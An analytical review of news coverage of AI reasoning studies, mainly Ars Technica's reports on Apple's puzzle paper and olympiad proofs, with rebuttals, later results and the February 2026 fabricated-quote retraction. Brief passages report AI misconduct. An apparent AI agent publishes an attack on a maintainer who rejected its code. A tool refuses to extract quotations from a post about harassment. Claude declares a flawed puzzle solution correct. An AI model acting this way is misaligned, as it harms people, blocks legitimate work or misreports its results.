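Willison suggested to Edwards that the models may have reached their context limit, the maximum amount of text they can process. On his own site, Willison (2025) repeated the point about output tokens and added that he cared more about whether the models were useful than about whether they could solve such puzzles. The objection is correct for the largest towers. One person who replicated the test, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, found that each move takes about ten tokens, so none of the models could write out a solution for more than 13 disks. Apple tested up to 20 disks, which take more than a million moves.

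Marcus replied in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that token limits do not explain the collapse at eight disks, because 255 moves need only about 2,550 tokens. The revised paper leaves out towers of more than 12 disks and still shows the collapse.

A limit on effort fits the results better. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, argued that developers train models to save effort. He thought reinforcement learning had taught them to give approximate answers, as a person would with five minutes for an hour's work. In *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Goedecke (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 the ten-disk puzzle. The model decided almost at once that "generating all those moves manually is impossible", then looked for a shortcut and failed. When Lawrence Chan (2025) repeated the test for *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, Claude 3.7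 Sonnet behaved similarly from nine disks up. It stated the algorithm, said the task needed too many tokens, and wrote out a wrong list of moves without working through them. The replicator Mowshowitz quoted put the change at about seven disks.

This would explain both the shorter chains of thought and the sudden rise in Claude's error rate. It is less clear that the models could have finished if they had kept going. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Short requests remove the output limit, but errors can still accumulate across requests. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks on, mostly by making legal moves back and forth without progress,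 which looks more like lacking a plan than making a mistake in carrying one out.

### Writing the program instead

The most widely shared rebuttal was a short comment by Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran few trials. He also concedes that the collapse comes well before the output limit, and attributes this to models choosing to stop. According to The Decoder, Lawsen had meant the paper as a joke and found its success "kind of scary". Marcus called it error-ridden in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

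Marcus counted the programs as a victory for his position, since code is symbolic. Apple's researchers replied that the standard solutions are probably in the training data, so reproducing one is little evidence of understanding. Both points are fair, but the programs do show that the models had access to a correct method when they failed to list the moves. That also makes the result of the experiment with the supplied algorithm less surprising. Goedecke and Chan both observed that the models already had the algorithm, so supplying it could hardly help.

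The revised paper answers this with a second experiment. The models received an algorithm for checker jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again did no better. But the algorithm in the paper's appendix is a general search that tries each possible move and backtracks when stuck. Following it takes about as much exploration as solving the puzzle unaided, so the experiment does not test whether a model can carry out prescribed steps.

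Goedecke doubted that most people could write out a thousand moves correctly, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason. Marcus admitted that many people fail with eight disks, but argued that people invented computers to do such work reliably and that artificial general intelligence should be just as reliable. That demand is reasonable, but a system can fail to meet it and still reason.

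### Early failure in river crossing

Neither a shortage of tokens nor a small, steady error rate can explain Claude's results on river crossing. With three pairs and a boat for two, the solution takes 11 moves, and Claude made its first mistake as early as move four. The same model was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. Goedecke acknowledged that early failure on the other puzzles was the best argument against him.

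Part of the original river-crossing result was a mistake. Lawsen pointed out that no more than five pairs can cross with a boat that holds three, yet Apple had scored models on six pairs or more. Apple's researchers dropped those cases from the revised paper, explaining that a larger boat would change the structure of the puzzle, but they never plainly admit that the cases had no solution. They are right, however, that the models were already failing at three pairs.

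Chan's explanation is that a tower needs only a fixed routine, whereas a river crossing requires a search through many possible moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found strong support for this. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, which needs nearly 200 crossings, but had most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat. Four seats allow a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, over and over, but three seats allow no routine that simple.

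Even so, some failures came from misapplying the rules rather than from searching. In one example Apple published, Claude rejected a safe position in the two-pair puzzle because it thought an actor was unprotected, although the actor's own agent was present. It then overlooked a real violation and declared its solution correct. Apple's researchers suspected that larger river-crossing puzzles were rare on the web, but Chan, a critic of their paper, found plenty of three-pair solutions there under names such as "missionaries and cannibals". He also noticed that models did much better when the prompt used a familiar name. Sometimes they gave the right answer after a chain of thought that had failed to find it. This suggests they had memorised the answer, and it is the best evidence for pattern matching in the episode.

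The revision also softened the abstract. The version on Apple's web page for *The Illusion of Thinking* refers to "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", but the revised abstract leaves out "crucial" and "true".

### Gold medals and open problems

Models soon improved at writing proofs. In July 2025, four months after the US olympiad, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad perfectly, according to a Google statement quoted by Tsai (2025). That was enough for a gold medal. The failures reported in *Proof or Bluff?* therefore reflected the models of the time and how developers had trained them.

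In May 2026 OpenAI's model solved a research problem, the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model did this in its own chain of thought, without Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard problems. The following month Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described these results in his posts *The Mathocalypse* and *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. All three proofs have versions for Lean.

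AI systems can therefore sustain long arguments in which every step is valid, though they don't always succeed. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems and in October posted solutions or progress on 372. Apple had tested whether models could carry out a thousand routine steps on demand, which is a different achievement from finding one valid proof among many attempts.

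### A training quirk or an inference horizon

Bubeck thinks Apple's results are wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that they came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. The magazine did not report what the quirk was, but Bryan's account of trained economy would fit. Subbarao Kambhampati thinks Apple found a real limit, which he calls the "inference horizon", meaning how far a model's training lets it follow a series of steps. He thinks newer models have extended the horizon unevenly by learning from more examples, and that most of the time they have probably not learned the underlying algorithm.

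On both accounts, newer models should solve larger puzzles. If the collapse was only a quirk, accuracy should now decline gradually as the number of steps grows and slips accumulate. If Kambhampati is right, accuracy should still drop sharply, but at a higher number of steps than before, and the drop should come sooner on unfamiliar procedures.

Tests from 2026 measure something close to this, called state tracking, which means keeping a correct record of a situation that changes at every step. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) reports how well models predicted what computer programs would do. GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.5, got 93 percent of short outputs right and 77 percent of long ones, but only about 65 percent of questions about a program's internal state. Its overall score was 75 percent with reasoning set high and 25 percent with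 reasoning off. Accuracy was lower on long outputs but did not collapse, which favours Bubeck, though in a separate test on one library routine the best model setting answered only 6 of 120 tasks.

Other results are closer to Kambhampati's prediction. Petty and colleagues found that the accuracy of leading models falls sharply on the harder kinds of state tracking as sequences get longer, according to *Evaluating Physically Grounded Procedural Reasoning in VLMs through Real-World Execution* (2026). In that paper's own test, models writing crochet patterns frequently lost track of the work within the first few rounds. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) argues that understanding much real source code requires more state tracking than current models can do. None of these experiments repeats Apple's puzzles on the newest models, so the dispute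 remains open.

Models can do considerably better with tools. In June 2026, *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* compared writing code with reasoning in words on 40 algorithmic tasks, using six models. The models did better when they wrote a program and an ordinary computer ran it. A model can also keep track of a long calculation if software does the arithmetic. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls, each depending on earlier results. In most of the runs it completed, the fingerprint was exactly correct. If errors are independent, getting more than half of such runs right takes an accuracy above 99.6 percent per call. A model at that threshold would still finish a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi only about 3 percent of the time.

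## How accurate and balanced the reports were

A news report can describe a study correctly under a headline that exaggerates it, or quote several critics and still get the numbers wrong. It therefore makes sense to judge the Ars Technica reports by four separate standards:

- Facts: the report gives the study's authors, methods and results correctly.
- Headline: the headline claims no more than the study found.
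- Independent voices: the report includes people who had no part in the study, some of whom disagree with it.
- Follow-up: the outlet corrects its mistakes and tells readers when later evidence changes the picture.

| Report | Facts | Headline | Independent voices | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, o1 launch | Credits the best scores to the wrong model | Fair | Several, including sceptics | Later articles explain the term "reasoning" |
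| October 2024, GSM-Symbolic | Right, apart from a mismatched baseline for GPT-4o | Too strong for the best models | Marcus, who agrees with the study | August 2025 report restates the findings |
| April 2025, olympiad proofs | Averages right, "no perfect score" wrong | Fair, but the subheading is too strong | Links to Marcus's newsletter | June report repeats the error |
| June 2025, Apple's puzzles | Several slips | Fair | Four, on both sides | July report on olympiad gold does not refer back |
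| August 2025, letter puzzles | Wrong university at first | Too broad | None | Ars Technica corrected the university |

### Factual slips

The June 2025 report has the most slips. Edwards attributed the olympiad study to the US Mathematical Olympiad, but it was by Petrov and colleagues at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, an institute of Sofia University. He also described checker jumping as "eliminating pieces", as in ordinary draughts, although in Apple's puzzle the pieces swap places and none are removed.

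The mistake about checkers is harmless. The wrong attribution matters more, because it lends a university team's study the authority of the competition's organisers, and because it spread. MacDailyNews quoted the sentence the next day in *New Apple study challenges whether AI models truly think through problems* (2025). It is unclear whether Ars Technica later corrected either mistake. It did correct an error in Orland's August report, which at first placed the "brittle mirage" researchers at the University of Arizona instead of Arizona State University. An excerpt on the discussion site Slashdot still has the original wording.

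Edwards was also imprecise about which models Apple had tested. His opening sentence named o1 and o3, and he gave GPT-4o as an example of a standard model. Shojaee and colleagues mention o1 and o3 in their introduction, but they tested only one OpenAI model, the smaller o3-mini. They mostly avoided OpenAI's models because the company hides the raw chains of thought, which they wanted to study.

Edwards then wrote that "these same models" had mostly scored under 5 percent on the olympiad, with only one reaching 25 percent. This conflicts with his own April report that o3 scored about 22 percent. His April warning about contamination justified treating that score with caution, but not replacing it with a lower one.

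The most serious error is Edwards's claim, made in April and repeated in June, that none of the nearly 200 proof solutions had received a perfect score. In the paper's first version, none of the nearly 150 solutions, from six models, received a perfect score. Petrov and colleagues then added Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, with 24 attempts each, which raised the total from 144 to 192. Grok 3 earned full marks once, and Gemini solved the problem in six attempts, though not always with full marks. Edwards seems to have updated the number of solutions but kept the old conclusion.

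One perfect solution from Grok 3 would matter little by itself, but Gemini's six show that the best model of spring 2025 could sometimes write a sound olympiad proof, at least for the easier problems. Edwards correctly reported Gemini's average of 10.1 points out of 42, but readers who were also told that no solution was perfect would have assumed those points were partial credit for failed proofs.

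### Headlines

Orland's October 2024 headline, *Apple study exposes deep cracks in LLMs' "reasoning" capabilities*, fits one of Apple's two main results, that adding irrelevant sentences like the one about small kiwis sharply reduced every model's accuracy. It doesn't fit the other, that new names and numbers barely affected GPT-4o. The headline lacked this caution, but Orland reported GPT-4o's small drop in the article. WIRED, which Condé Nast also owns, republished the article under a harsher headline, *Apple Engineers Show How Flimsy AI "Reasoning" Can Be*.

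The Decoder covered the same study under a more careful headline, *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities*. The word "question" presents the conclusion as the researchers' view and leaves room for disagreement. However, the headline makes the study sound as if it were about OpenAI, when most of the 25 models came from other developers.

The August 2025 headline, *LLMs' "simulated reasoning" abilities are a "brittle mirage," researchers find*, is harder to defend. The researchers had trained small models on letter puzzles, but Orland's opening paragraphs describe this setup only as "a carefully controlled LLM environment". One Slashdot reader pointed out that the main model had four layers and represented each token with 32 numbers. The reader guessed that a leading commercial model has perhaps 128 layers and more than 10,000 numbers per token, and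 concluded that the study had nothing to do with large language models.

That objection goes a little too far, since the small models use the same basic design and the researchers later added larger ones, but it does apply to the headline. Zhao and colleagues are partly to blame, because they drew conclusions about LLMs in general and the phrase "brittle mirage" is theirs. But their title, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, is a question, and the headline presents it as a finding.

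Edwards's headlines on the olympiad and puzzle studies were milder. The April headline said that the models "don't yet live up to their billing", which was true of their proofs, and the word "yet" allowed for improvement. The April subheading went further and asserted that top models "lack reasoning needed for Math Olympiad proofs", which Gemini's successful attempts contradict. The June headline said that Apple's study challenged whether models truly reason, which is close to how the researchers put it.

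### Who got to comment

The June report is the best of the series by this standard. Edwards quoted Marcus in support of Apple's conclusion and three people against it: the economist Kevin Bryan, the software engineer Sean Goedecke and Willison, whom he interviewed. He also included the researchers' warning that their puzzles represent "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". Edwards had already covered the main rebuttals when Tech Brew reported six days later, in the subheading of *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025), that the paper had drawn several.

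Edwards was less balanced in quoting Marcus. He quoted Marcus calling it "truly embarrassing" that LLMs cannot reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi, but left out Marcus's concession in the same essay that many people fail at it too. Readers would have learned more from that concession by the study's best-known supporter than from another objection by a critic.

Orland's October 2024 report had one outside source, Marcus, who had been making the same argument for decades. He could explain why the result might matter, but he was unlikely to look for faults in it. The August 2025 report quoted only the paper. A commenter later raised the question of size, which any researcher who trains language models could have raised before publication.

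The Decoder did somewhat better with the October study. Its outside expert, the AI researcher François Chollet, agreed with Apple too, and called the study "one more piece of evidence to add to the pile". But the article also gave evidence on the other side, including a benchmark on which o1 solved machine-learning engineering tasks, and suggested that part of the disagreement came from vague words such as "reasoning". For the letter-puzzle study, The Decoder tried the paper's leap-year question on newer models itself.

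The counter-evidence in October was not very relevant, because a model can be good at engineering tasks and still wrongly subtract the small kiwis in a math problem. The coverage should have asked how much the scores would vary by chance. The Decoder reported that Llama-8B's scores ranged from 70 to 80 percent and Phi-3's from 75 to 90, and took this as a sign that existing scores were unreliable. Chance alone can produce gaps of about that size, so a statistician would have been more useful to either outlet than a second AI researcher with a known position.

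### What Ars Technica published later

The olympiad scores that Edwards cited were already going out of date by June 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think had solved one of the harder problems from the same US olympiad by May. Epoch AI's analyst had written at the time of the contest that existing models had much of the "raw material" for such problems and might need only minor improvements.

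The clearest occasion for a follow-up came on 21 July, less than three months after the April report. OpenAI had announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, under the same time limits as the human contestants. The April report had found this ability lacking. In *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, Edwards (2025) explained what was new about the result, but he didn't mention the earlier study or use the term "simulated reasoning".

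Edwards focused on how OpenAI announced the result. The company had organised its own grading, by three former medallists who had to agree on each solution, and he rightly pointed out that nobody independent had confirmed the score. The accusation in the headline is less well supported. Edwards wrote that OpenAI appeared to have violated an embargo agreement, but he also quoted an olympiad coordinator who said that OpenAI was not among the companies cooperating with the organisers, so it is unclear whether the company had agreed to an embargo. Noam Brown of OpenAI said, in a statement that Willison reproduced, that a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. Edwards included an earlier version of this denial, along with the coordinator's claim that the announcement came before the ceremony ended.

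The Decoder also warned that the result had not yet been independently confirmed. It then added dated updates to its article, including an OpenAI researcher's statement that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work". The statement helps readers judge whether the model had a general ability or special preparation, and the date shows when this information became known.

Ars Technica returned to the question in November 2025 with a report first headlined *Researchers isolate memorization from reasoning in AI neural networks*. It covered work by Goodfire, a start-up that studies how AI models work internally. The researchers removed parts of a model that they associated with memorised text. The model lost 97 percent of its ability to recite training data word for word but kept nearly all of what the report called its "logical reasoning".

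The report's opening presents this as evidence that the two functions work through "completely separate neural pathways", but the figures it gives show differences of degree. In one layer of OLMo-7B, an open model, the half of the components most associated with memorisation were 23 percent more active on memorised text than on other text, and the tenth at the opposite end were 26 percent more active on general text. Both groups were active on both kinds of text. The paper, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), also links the removed components to mathematics and the recall of facts, and performance on such tasks fell more where they relied on those components. Most of the earlier Ars Technica reports had treated mathematics as a test of reasoning, so memory and reasoning are less clearly separated than the headline implies.

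In its November report, Ars Technica also defined reasoning as "solving new problems using general principles" and assumed that language models do some of it. Three months earlier, the site had called that ability a mirage in a headline. The two studies used different models and could both be right, but the opening of the later report doesn't reconcile them.

Ars Technica does not appear to have published an article in 2026 that compares its earlier reports with that year's mathematical proofs. Quanta Magazine did something close to this in July 2026. It interviewed people on several sides of the question, including William Merrill, who worked on the study in which strings of dots replaced a readable chain of thought, and Pavel Izmailov, who works for Anthropic and doubts that reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought. Comparing the two is a little unfair to a daily news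 site, because Quanta had an extra year of results and much more time to write. But Ars Technica could easily have updated the July 2025 report with a line and a link.

### The February 2026 retraction

On 13 February 2026 Ars Technica published an article by Edwards and Orland about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the programming language Python. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an apparent AI agent, which then published an attack on him. Several quotations that the article attributed to Shambaugh's blog did not appear there. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, Shambaugh said he had never written or said them and had never talked to Ars Technica.

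The site withdrew the article. In its *Editor's Note* (15 February 2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this "a serious failure of our standards". He wrote that the site had reviewed recent work and found no further problems, and that the case appeared to be isolated. He also apologised to Shambaugh.

Edwards took full responsibility the same day. He said he had been working from bed with a fever and had tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's post. The tool refused because the post discussed harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and mistook the resulting paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words. According to TheWrap, he acknowledged to readers that he had not checked the quotations against the blog. Edwards said that the article's text was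 human-written and that Orland had "no role in this error". By 28 February his page on the site described him in the past tense, and Dupré confirmed in Futurism that the company had dismissed him (*Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*).

The episode is a reason to check Edwards's earlier quotations. Fisher's assurance may not cover them, because he did not say how far back the review of "recent work" went. The five main reports on reasoning, published from September 2024 to August 2025, were six to seventeen months old by then. But most of their sources are public. The sentence about current evaluations that Edwards quoted in the June 2025 report matches the abstract of Apple's paper word for word. Mirzadeh's remark is in Marcus's essay, and the line from DeepSeek-R1 is in Goedecke's post. The interview with Willison has no public transcript, though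 he made the same point about token limits on his own site.

The errors in the earlier reports are more ordinary, such as an outdated sentence about perfect scores or a misunderstood puzzle. Nothing suggests that an AI tool caused them. The retraction also does not make the studies' results less reliable, since Petrov, Shojaee and their colleagues published their methods and scores independently of Ars Technica's coverage.
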